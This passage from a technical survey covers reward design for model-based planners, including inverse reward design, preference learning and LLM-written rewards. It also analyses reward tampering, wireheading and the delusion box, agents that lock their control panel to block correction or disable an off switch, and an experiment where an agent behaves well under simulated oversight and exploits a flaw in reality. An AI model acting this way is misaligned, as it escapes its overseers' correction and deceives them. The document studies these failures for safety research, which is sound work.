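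The conclusion changes if the owner tested the robot in a yard with a flower bed. Suppose the owner chose between a reward with the penalty, which leads to route B, and one without it, which leads to route A. With $\beta = 1$, an owner who did not care about the flowers would omit the penalty with probability $e^4/(e^4 + e^2)$, or 88%. An owner who did care would omit it with probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^2)$, or about 5%. The omission is now strong evidence that the owner does not care, and the probability that the flowers matter falls from 50% to 5%. Route A is worth about 3.7 on average, so the robot drives across.

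This depends heavily on how skilled the robot assumes the owner is. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that the flowers matter falls only to 44%, route A is worth about 1.8, and the robot goes around after all. A high $\beta$ would work badly for an owner who tested the robot near flowers and did not notice the damage.

### Planning for the worst case

Averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with one average reward, so the degree of uncertainty doesn't affect the plan. If crossing the flower bed lowers the reward by 0 or 3 with equal probability, route A's average reward is 2.5 and the robot crosses the bed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a set of possible rewards from the distribution and chose the plan with the highest worst-case reward. Route A's worst-case reward is 1, so the robot takes route B.

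They tested this in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The designer had not thought of lava, which covered 5% of the squares in the final test and none in training. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava because the reward did not penalise it. The cautious robot mostly avoided lava, because the designer's choice was equally consistent with rewards that penalise lava and rewards that do not. It also did better when one of its two sensors read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, because it headed for a target that both sensors detected.

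In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and saw each square as 50 numbers. Inverse reward design still reduced the number of trips through lava. The improvement was smaller when the written reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before any cautious planning took place. No people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random.

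A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Its plan also depends on the reference point used to measure features. If an engineer measures every feature relative to one particular action, that action scores zero under all possible rewards, and the planner will choose it unless another action is better under every one of them. Measuring features relative to their average in the training environment worked best in the grid world, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to vary between situations.

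In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the inference takes as known the written reward, the set of rewards the designer chose from, and how the agent behaves under each of them. It also needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible true reward before the evidence comes in. If no reward in that set gives any weight to flowers, inference cannot protect them. Inference also fails if the features cannot express what the designer wants. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if terrain is described by its colour values, no weighted sum of red, green and blue is likely to match the designer's intent.

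The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because $Z(w)$ requires solving a planning problem for each reward that the designer could have written. An approximation that needs less compute is to work out how the written reward would have made the robot behave in the training environment, then infer the intended reward as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times.

### Learning an MPC objective from comparisons

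Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be essential. A common question is which of two trajectories the person prefers, and the answers can be used to train an objective that an MPC planner uses directly. Krupa and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula, with costs in place of returns, to train a cost function that gives the preferred trajectory a lower cost. A network that took both trajectories as input might predict choices just as well, but it would not produce a cost for a single plan that the planner could minimise.

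Their planner did well on preferences that followed a quadratic cost. They also tested it on preferences of a different form, while still learning a quadratic cost. A program chose whichever trajectory brought the three masses on springs to rest sooner, breaking ties in favor of the smaller peak force.

| Cost function | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Median steps to settle | Longest | Average peak force |
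|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 comparisons | 90.6% | 16 | over 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 comparisons | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 400 comparisons | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 comparisons | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

With 20 comparisons, the learned cost predicted preferences better than random weights, but the masses took longer to settle than with random weights. With 1,000, they settled a little sooner than with random weights, but the peak force was more than four times as large. Force counted in the preference only to break ties, and the researchers had removed the limits on force for this test. A person who mostly cares about speed but objects to violent movements would need to express that in the comparisons, or an engineer would have to set a separate limit.

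Collecting hundreds of comparisons takes time, so El Hasnaouy and colleagues looked for ways to choose the most useful ones. One of their methods picks from a pool of recorded pairs by multiplying the model's uncertainty about which trajectory the person will prefer by a measure of variety. Choosing by uncertainty alone would select pairs of nearly identical trajectories, where the prediction is always close to 50% and the person's answer adds little information. The variety measure is higher for pairs whose two trajectories differ from each other and from earlier pairs. Both trajectories in a pair must start from the same state, because otherwise a person would prefer one that began at the goal.

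With 20 initial pairs and 20 chosen pairs, this method produced a controller about as good as one trained on 300 pairs. The simulated judge preferred it for 101 of 200 starting states. The other method generates new trajectories with the current controller, and the judge preferred its result for 98 starting states. El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that this second method can get stuck because nothing makes it explore.

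A real user would have to do more work than the 40 comparisons. In every round the researchers trained the cost function twice, from different starting points, and kept the version whose controller settled faster in simulation. A user would have had to compare the two controllers each time. The simulated judge could also decide every pair, whereas Bakshi and Bose's human labellers found many close pairs too difficult to judge. A method that selects uncertain pairs may show people more of these.

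Both groups gave the planner the exact dynamics. UBP2, the method of Nabail and colleagues, learns dynamics, reward and terminal value together, with no data to begin with. It scores an imagined trajectory by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \big(\mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q\big),$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_q$ are the predicted reward and terminal value, and $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_q$ measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value. Adding the uncertainty sends the robot to states where it has something to learn.

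The bonus for uncertainty about the reward had little effect. Average success over ten simulated arm tasks was 75.5% without it and 76.1% with the full method. Success fell to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertain dynamics and to 69.3% without the rule for choosing comparisons. These variants had only five runs per task, so small differences mean little, but much of the benefit seems to come from learning the dynamics faster and choosing better comparisons.

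The comparisons in UBP2 use behaviour the robot has already carried out, whereas ReQueST shows imagined behaviour. With UBP2, people can therefore object only after the robot has acted, but errors in the dynamics model cannot mislead them. As in the other two studies, a program answered in place of people, and in UBP2 it used the simulator's true reward.

### Letting a language model write the reward

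Labels and comparisons take up a person's time for every new task. A language model can write a reward from a sentence or two. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 to turn instructions such as "open the drawer" into a reward function for an MPC planner. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the desired motion in plain words, and then translates the description into code. The reward has the form

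$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each $r_i$ measures a gap, for example between the height of the robot's body and a target height $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 chooses the targets and weights, but the researchers wrote the terms in advance.

The system was tested on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a 20-jointed hand. It solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a method in which the language model called ready-made movement skills. Describing the motion before writing the reward code was important. When GPT-4 wrote the code directly, it often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand towards the handle. Such a reward favours the right outcome but does not guide a planner with a short horizon towards it.

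Users could watch the motion and correct it in conversation. One user used four instructions to get the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. Some of the planner's movements were too fast for a physical arm, so the researchers added a hand-written term for steady motion before trying to push and grasp real objects.

The 90% figure measures whether the robot did what the instruction asked. Lifting an object, for instance, counted as a success if the object stayed above 40 centimetres for a second, even if the robot knocked everything else off the table. So the experiment does not show whether GPT-4 would include considerations that the user left out. A programmer can forget to write down that people dislike having their flowers crushed. A language model might well be able to supply that fact, but it can penalise crushing flowers only if one of the available terms refers to them. Yu and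 colleagues also note that some wishes, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to put into words, and that their system could not write rewards that change over time.

*CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) removed some of these restrictions. Its language model writes the cost function for an MPPI planner itself, using any quantity it can compute from the available positions, states and actions. It can also divide a task into stages with a separate cost for each. For pushing an object, the cost might combine the object's distance from its target, a penalty whenever the robot is not touching it, and a penalty for large actions. The language model also suggests where to touch the object, but the planner treats this as a preference and can still find a better contact point nearby.

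Yu and colleagues' planner used a physics simulator with known properties, but CoRAL has to estimate some of them. A second model estimates each object's mass and friction from a picture, and the planner simulates its candidate plans using these estimates. After a set number of failed attempts, the language model reviews a record of what happened. If an object moved less than predicted, it may raise the estimated mass. It can also change the weights in the cost function or propose a different way of touching the object. The planner runs ten times a second and the language model about once a second, so the robot can keep moving while the language model works.

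Cicek and colleagues report that CoRAL raised success rates by more than 50% on average over earlier systems on unfamiliar tasks that depend on contact, such as flipping an object against a wall. They tested it in simulation and on a physical arm. The system needs a 3D model of every object it handles. It also relies on the language model to distinguish a wrong physics estimate from a badly chosen cost function. If the system raised its estimate of an object's mass when the problem was the cost function, the dynamics model would become less accurate.

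The language model also revises the cost function only after a failure. If the delivery robot reaches the door by crossing the flower bed, and the success test checks only whether it arrived, the language model leaves the cost function unchanged. CoRAL stores the cost functions of successful episodes and reuses them for similar tasks, so the robot could use the same cost function, still with no penalty for crossing flower beds, in another garden.

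## Whether the planner is moved by the reward function or by the reward signal

In the examples so far, the robot could not interfere with how its reward is computed. A physical robot may be able to touch the sensor that its reward depends on, or the computer that stores the reward function. When an agent gains reward by interfering with either of these instead of doing the task, researchers call it reward tampering. Driving over the flowers is not reward tampering, because the robot exploits a gap in the reward function without interfering with the sensor or the computer.

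Suppose the delivery robot has a bumper switch that closes when the robot touches the door, and the robot can also press this switch with its arm in one step. The engineer could award the 10 points for arrival when the switch reads closed. The planner would then predict that pressing the switch ends the task with a return of 10 − 1 = 9, while driving to the door along route A returns 4, so the robot would press the switch and deliver nothing.

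The engineer could instead award the 10 points when the predicted position is at the door. The robot then drives straight there, which returns 4, because pressing the switch first wastes a step and returns 3. The planner and the dynamics model are the same in both versions, and the model correctly predicts that the arm will close the switch. With the switch reward, a better model or a more thorough search only makes the planner more likely to find the plan that uses the arm to press the switch.

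### The delusion box

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents that maximise expected rewards, which is not what people want from them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an alternative from his paper. An agent whose goal is to get high numbers out of a box has a reason to interfere with the box. An observation-utility maximiser instead has its own utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. It applies this function to the observations it predicts, so it gains nothing by interfering with a box. According to *Embedded Agency*, the problem of wireheading then "vanishes". Wireheading is an older name for reward tampering, after rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres.

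An MPC planner with a known reward function resembles Dewey's alternative because it computes every reward itself instead of receiving it from the environment. But computing its own rewards does not stop the robot with the switch reward from tampering.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which replaces an agent's observations with whatever the agent programs it to show. They considered four idealised agents:

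- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time.
- A goal-seeking agent applies a fixed function to its observations to check whether it has reached its goal. It programs the box to show observations that pass the check.
- A prediction-seeking agent earns utility by predicting its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable.
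- A knowledge-seeking agent earns utility by ruling out possible explanations of its environment. It does not use the box consistently, because the box hides what it has yet to learn.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they work out how confident it must be that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to this, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Per step, using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

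$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs a probability of 67%, and one that expects 0.9 needs 91%. Exploration can raise the probability to either level if the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent is closest to an MPC planner with a known reward. Its goal function is fixed, and it can evaluate the function for any imagined future, but the function's only inputs are observations. The switch reward has the same weakness. Fixing the reward function removes the incentive to change it, but not the incentive to change its inputs. Ring and Orseau's agents have unlimited computing power, and most of their results are informal arguments, so the results describe an incentive rather than predict what a particular robot will do.

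### Scoring the predicted world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should compute utility from its learned model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, an agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of a variable. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable can guess right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, so it averages 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its sensor, but it leaves the sensor alone because it would otherwise lose track of the variable and average only 0.5.

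Hibbard supports the proposal with two such examples but gives no general proof. He also notes that the incentive to keep observing disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model of it.

The proposal requires someone to specify which part of the learned model the utility function should use, such as the part that represents the delivery robot being at the door. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model. His later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model must be accurate, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading.

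A reward attached to the wrong number in the learned state is harder to notice. Suppose the switch closed exactly when the robot reached the door in every recorded trip. A number that tracks the switch then fits the records as well as one that tracks arrival. If the engineer attaches the 10 points to the number that tracks the switch, the planner again assigns a value of 9 to pressing the switch, even though the reward is now a function of the model's state.

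Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss what would make a learned state represent the world. Representing progress on the task helps a model predict observations only if some possible future observation reveals that progress. In one example, an agent meant to collect diamonds can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera's view, and can also clear them away. To predict what the camera will show once the pictures are gone, a model has to keep track of the real diamonds. For the delivery robot, useful training data would include trips on which someone pressed the switch far from the door and the camera then showed where the robot was.

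Retraining the model can also change what the reward function measures. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would favour the opposite behaviour after retraining. An engineer who updates a world model therefore has to check the reward function again, even if nobody has edited it.

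When a planner scores plans by their distance to a goal image, the score depends on what the camera would see. A robot told to tidy a table could instead hold a photograph of a tidy table up to the camera, and the planner would give this plan a high score if its model predicted the resulting image correctly. The maze and block-pushing tests of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel included no such photograph, so success in them is weak evidence about this risk.

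Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward function that takes the whole history of observations and actions as its input. Such a function could withhold the 10 points if the robot had used its arm on the switch. They show that whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a history-based reward function can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only for following that policy exactly. But an engineer who knew the policy could program the robot to follow it without a reward function. A useful reward function has to reward success without specifying every action, and that again requires inputs that distinguish success from tampering.

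### Judging the future by the present function

The robot might also be able to change the reward function itself. Suppose one step at its control panel would raise the bonus for arriving from 10 to 1,000. A planner that adds up the rewards it expects to receive values this plan at 1,000 − 7 = 993. A planner that scores the same plan with its current reward function values it at 10 − 7 = 3, so it ignores the panel and drives directly to the door, which scores 4.

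Let $\phi_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function at time $t$. At time $k$, the two planners maximise

$$\sum_{t>k} r(s_t;\phi_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} r(s_t;\phi_k).$$

Everitt and colleagues use the term "current-reward-function optimisation" for planning with $\phi_k$ throughout, and trace the idea to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber on programs that can rewrite their own code. Standard MPC with a known reward already works this way. It applies the reward function stored in the planner to every predicted state and does not predict what that function will be later.

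A diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences can show when scoring plans with the present reward function removes the incentive to tamper. An agent can have a reason to influence the reward function only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through the reward function, to the rewards it is maximising. Scoring with the present function cuts the direct arrow from later reward functions to those rewards, but other chains can remain, so ruling out the incentive requires further conditions.

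One condition is that the reward function must be private, meaning its settings cannot directly affect the world. If a neighbour's gate opens only for robots whose settings include a flower penalty, the delivery robot may have a reason to change its settings to get through. The score must also depend only on the predicted states, not on the settings at the time those states occur. If the planner predicts how changes to its reward function will affect its later actions, the settings must also carry no information about how the environment behaves. Otherwise, the robot might change a setting just to learn from the owner's response.

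### Planners that learn to predict rewards

MuZero, a 2019 program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches over future moves with a learned model. Like Dreamer and TD-MPC2, it starts without a reward function and trains a network to predict the rewards in its records. All three systems then use the predictions to choose or train their behaviour. If the records contain no tampering with the reward signal, the network can fit them equally well by predicting success at the task or by predicting the signal that reports success.

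This ambiguity matters even if the network leans towards the task. Suppose the delivery robot assigns probability $q$ to the hypothesis that the switch earns the reward, and $1-q$ to the hypothesis that arrival does. Consider a plan that presses the switch and then drives to the door. It returns 9 if the switch is what counts, because the task ends at once, and 3 if arrival is. Driving straight to the door returns 4 either way. A planner that averages over the two hypotheses will press the switch whenever

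$$9q + 3(1-q) > 4,$$

which is true for any $q$ above 1/6. A planner that maximises its worst-case return would drive straight to the door.

The robot's records may also stop being ambiguous between task success and the reward signal. If the robot presses the switch once by accident, it receives and records the 10 points. A network that had predicted task success now has an error on this transition, and further training moves it towards predicting the signal. A reward function written in terms of position would not change. Training that makes a reward predictor accurate can therefore also make the planner rate tampering highly.

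Such a system will not necessarily pursue the signal above everything else. When a reward arrives, training may associate it with anything the state represents at the time, including the door, the parcel and the end of the route as well as the switch. The planner may then value several of these things and give the signal little weight. If it has never encountered tampering, it may plan for the outcomes that came with reward in the past. Saying that a system trained on rewards "wants reward" assumes that it learned to value the signal rather than something correlated with it.

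This argument is weaker for a system designed to search for plans with high predicted reward. If the system predicts reward accurately for tampering as well as for ordinary behaviour, it will give tampering the high score it earns in practice, and the search may find a plan that tampers. Giving the signal a small weight may not help much either, as the threshold of 1/6 illustrates. The training loss does not measure how a learned predictor scores tampering that is absent from its records, which depends on how the predictor generalises. *REALab* (2020) is a framework for testing tampering problems experimentally.

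### Resistance to correction

A planner that scores the future with its present reward function might score a plan higher if the plan prevents people from changing that function. Suppose the robot's present reward function has no term for flowers, and the owner intends to add the penalty of 3 for each square of flowers as soon as the robot has taken its first step. The robot could use that step to lock its control panel and prevent the change.

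If the planner accounts for how the correction will change its later behaviour, it predicts that the robot will go around the bed, which takes 8 steps and returns 2 under the current reward function. Locking the panel and driving through the flowers takes 7 steps and returns 3, so the robot locks the panel. If the planner instead assumes that it will carry out its whole plan regardless, it calculates a return of 4 for route A and 3 for locking the panel first. The robot then leaves the panel open, the owner adds the penalty, and the next search sends the robot around the flowers.

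In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed idealised agents that can change themselves at any step. If an agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, its best option is to install one that always returns the maximum. If it uses its present function but ignores how changes would affect its later actions, it is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do so by accident and perform badly afterwards. If it also takes those effects into account, it makes only changes that are harmless by its present function's standards. This last agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistake in the function.

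The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates the difference with a small grid world. An agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, and collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function and predicts the effect of a correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores that effect takes a direct route that happens to pass the user, so it is corrected and collects diamonds. It would have no reason to make a detour to be corrected.

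Standard MPC falls into the last group because it optimises a fixed sequence of actions. When it scores step 5 of a plan, it assumes that the robot will take the action listed for step 5, even if the reward function has changed by then. This assumption made the planner lose reward in Murphy's two-move example, but it also keeps the delivery robot from locking its panel. If engineers tried to recover the lost reward by giving the planner a model of its own replanning, and that model included changes to the reward function, the planner could acquire an incentive to resist those changes.

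Indifference also has a drawback. If the shortest route brushes against the control panel and might scramble the settings, an indifferent planner has no reason to take another route. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

The planner's indifference also applies only to changes in the reward function. If the owner can hold down a stop button, the effect on planning depends on how the robot records its data. If it records the commands that the planner sent, the dynamics model may learn that the robot stands still when the button is pressed, whatever the command. Over an eight-step horizon, the planner would then predict a return of −8 from standing still and 3 from disabling the button and then taking route A. If the robot instead records the actions it carried out,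 the data from when the button is held down show only that the robot did not try to move and did not move. The model does not learn that the button overrides commands, so disabling it would seem to waste a step.

### Experiments with an off switch

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested learning algorithms when the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. None of the algorithms was an MPC planner, and the experiments changed the agents' actions, not their reward functions. In one grid world, a supervisor could stop an agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random.

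| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it, while Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent's own policy will choose the next action. Neither accounts for overridden actions, so both leave the switch alone and underestimate the whisky's effects. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that actually followed, and the evolution strategy keeps whichever policies earn the most reward, so both learn to avoid the supervisor's interruptions as well as the whisky's effects. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores modifications to its actions in the long run if it keeps trying every action in every state.

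An MPC search makes a similar assumption to Q-learning, since it scores a plan as if the robot will carry out the listed actions. But many planners add a learned terminal value. If engineers fit it to the returns the robot collected, including those from interrupted trips, it may give lower values to states in which an interruption is likely. The planner could then steer away from the owner even though the search itself ignores interruptions.

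A third environment tested oversight by simulation. The agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and the reward function had a flaw that the agent could exploit in both. In reality, completing the task earned 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3. In the simulation, the rewards were 0 and 1. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the episode and the agent received a reward of −3.

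Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where exploiting the flaw went unpunished. The evolution strategy learned to complete the task in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the full reward of 3. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here despite their low rewards, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

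### Treating a correction as evidence

A planner can also predict corrections without resisting them if it treats them as information about a fixed goal. In the inverse reward design example, the delivery robot assigned equal probability to penalties of 0 and 5 for crossing the flower bed, and took route B for a return of 2. If the owner is about to say which penalty is correct, the robot can wait, then take route A for a return of 4 if the flowers do not matter or route B for a return of 2 if they do, for an average of 3. Blocking the correction would lower its expected return from 3 to 2, so it lets the owner speak.

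Dewey's value learners work on this principle. A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, argues that they cannot wirehead in the traditional sense because the update to their utility function is an abstract calculation, not a physical event. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the idea to reward signals, which its agent treats as evidence about a true utility function it cannot observe. A robot that treated its switch as evidence in this way would gain nothing by pressing it, because it would know that a press by its own arm is not evidence of a delivery.

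The designer has to specify how corrections relate to what the owner wants, because the agent never observes the true reward and so cannot learn this relationship from data alone. If the designer gets it wrong, the robot may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that values information about people's preferences may try to get it in unacceptable ways, such as forceful interrogation. *Embedded Agency* raises a related concern that observation-utility maximisers could have a reason to drug people if that made their task easier.

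To discourage such manipulation, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that uses the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent's real actions cannot change this hypothetical function, so the agent gains nothing by influencing people's answers. But it may also ignore people's actual corrections. If the delivery robot's harmless policy is to stay parked, the owner would never have seen it head for the flowers and might not have thought to add a penalty. The robot could then disregard the penalty the owner actually adds.

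## What safety constraints and guarantees rest on

Instead of putting a price on the flowers, the delivery robot's owner could forbid the robot to enter the flower bed. A penalty lowers a plan's score, so other parts of the plan can outweigh it. With a penalty of 3 for each of the two squares of flowers, route A returns −2 and route B returns 2. But if roadworks lengthened route B to 14 steps, it would return −4 and the robot would drive through the flowers. With a constraint, the planner discards every plan that enters the bed before it compares returns, so the length of the detour makes no difference:

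$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r(\hat{s}_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(\hat{s}_{t+k})=0 \;\text{ for } k=1,\dots,H.$$

Here $c$ is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other. A weaker constraint allows expected violations up to a fixed limit.

The planner checks the constraint $c$ on predicted states, so a rule against hitting glass won't stop a robot from hitting a closed glass door that its model predicts is open. Someone also has to specify which states are unsafe. The robot also needs a safe fallback in case the constraint rules out every plan the search finds.

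### Penalties that no reward can outweigh

A penalty can enforce a constraint if it is so large that no plan leading to a violation ever scores best. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) worked out how large it has to be in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their example is a car that can accelerate or brake. If it is travelling at 10 metres per second and braking slows it by 5 metres per second each second, it needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 8 metres ahead, the car has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable.

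The engineer specifies only the violations, which here are collisions. Which states are irrecoverable depends on the dynamics, and the planner identifies them by predicting future states. The predictions must extend far enough to include the violation, so the method assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to one within some number of steps $H^*$. For the car, $H^*$ is the number of steps it takes to stop, which is 10 steps of 0.2 seconds each.

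Suppose that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an agent that commits a violation receives $-C$ at every step from then on. An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin, for a total of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action leaves the agent some way of avoiding violations forever, which earns at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The first total is smaller than the second when

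$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The longer an agent can collect reward before the harm arrives, the larger the penalty has to be. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough for $H^* = 10$, because it recurs forever. The penalty has to be about 1.7 for $H^* = 100$ and about 151 for $H^* = 500$.

This derivation assumes deterministic dynamics that the agent knows exactly. For an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states and score each action by the worst of them. They prove that the best-scoring action is safe if the set always contains the true next state, the engineer has listed every violation, and some action has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Far from the training data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches that value, in which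 case the theorem doesn't apply.

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested trains a policy on 10-step imagined rollouts. The theorem does not cover this algorithm, because it averages over an ensemble instead of taking the worst case. Taking the worst case had made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated robots, the algorithm still matched or exceeded the returns of model-free methods for safe learning, with a fraction of the violations. They note that MPC could also use the penalty, but would need more computation while the robot is running.

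An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-based Planning Agents*, ask how large the reward at a goal must be to guarantee that a planner goes there. The discounted goal reward has to exceed the return of every trajectory that misses the goal. If other states give rewards of up to 1 per step, the planner looks 10 steps ahead and $\gamma = 0.9$, the goal reward must be at least about 19. Designers often pick an arbitrary large number such as 9999, which fails if some other state has a similarly large reward. The guarantee also requires a goal within reach, deterministic dynamics, a model that predicts every reward correctly, and a search that covers every trajectory.

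The weight of a penalty can also be set by hand. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, built a planner that multiplies the predicted probability of catastrophe by such a weight and subtracts the result from each plan's score. It learns to predict catastrophes from labelled states in practice environments, such as simulators, where a crash does no damage. A second version needs no labels and scores each plan by the average return over the worst half of its predicted outcomes. That version avoids a catastrophe only if the catastrophe also lowers the reward, so it might let a car cut a corner over the kerb to reach its goal sooner.

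### Checking constraints on imagined plans

A sampling planner can handle a penalty badly even when the penalty is large enough in theory. Suppose the cross-entropy method keeps the best 12 of 500 plans, and only 4 of the 500 avoid a hazard. The other 8 plans it keeps are unsafe, so the next round of samples moves towards the hazard.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) changes how the planner chooses the elite set. The planner runs every plan through an ensemble of dynamics models and rejects it if any model predicts a constraint violation. It then refits its sampling distribution to the highest-scoring of the remaining plans, even if only 4 remain. If it rejects every plan, it refits to those with the least predicted violation and keeps searching.

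The tests used simulated robots that had to reach a series of goals while staying out of hazard zones and, in some tasks, not touching vases. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 steps of training, averaged over three runs. All three planners used the same kinds of learned model.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy method | Cross-entropy method with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
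|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

On the first task, this lowered the violation rate from about 1.8% of steps to 0.16%. The robust planner earned slightly less reward because the quickest route to a goal often passes through the hazards.

Because the planner had no formula for unsafe states, a classifier learned to predict violations from the state, using a simulator signal that was 1 at each violation. The robot therefore had to commit violations before the classifier could learn to predict them. Liu and colleagues suggest using a simulator or records of past accidents for this stage. Since most recorded states were safe, a classifier that labeled every state safe would have been highly accurate, so they limited the share of safe examples in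 its training data. The planner will reject a plan that leads to a violation if the classifier and at least one dynamics model predict the violation correctly. But the simulator's programmer decided what counted as a violation, and a physical robot has no such signal unless someone builds one.

SPOWL, introduced in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), switches between planning and a trained policy that is meant to be safe. It builds on TD-MPC2 and learns to predict violations as well as rewards. A fixed limit on predicted violations worked badly. A low limit blocked exploration because the agent's early estimates of long-run violations were high, and raising the limit sharply increased violations. If the planner counts only the violations within its three-step horizon, a limit of one can still allow about 70 violations over a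 200-step episode.

SPOWL considers a plan if the model predicts at least as much reward as, and no more violations than, the average of the policy's imagined rollouts. It then executes the planned action only if its value estimates for that action are also at least as good as those for the policy's action, for both reward and violations. Otherwise it follows the policy. Planning supplied more than 60% of the actions.

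Each cell below gives the return and then the violation cost per episode after 5 million steps. SafeDreamer adds safety constraints to Dreamer, and TD-MPC2 has none.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Point robot, goals, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
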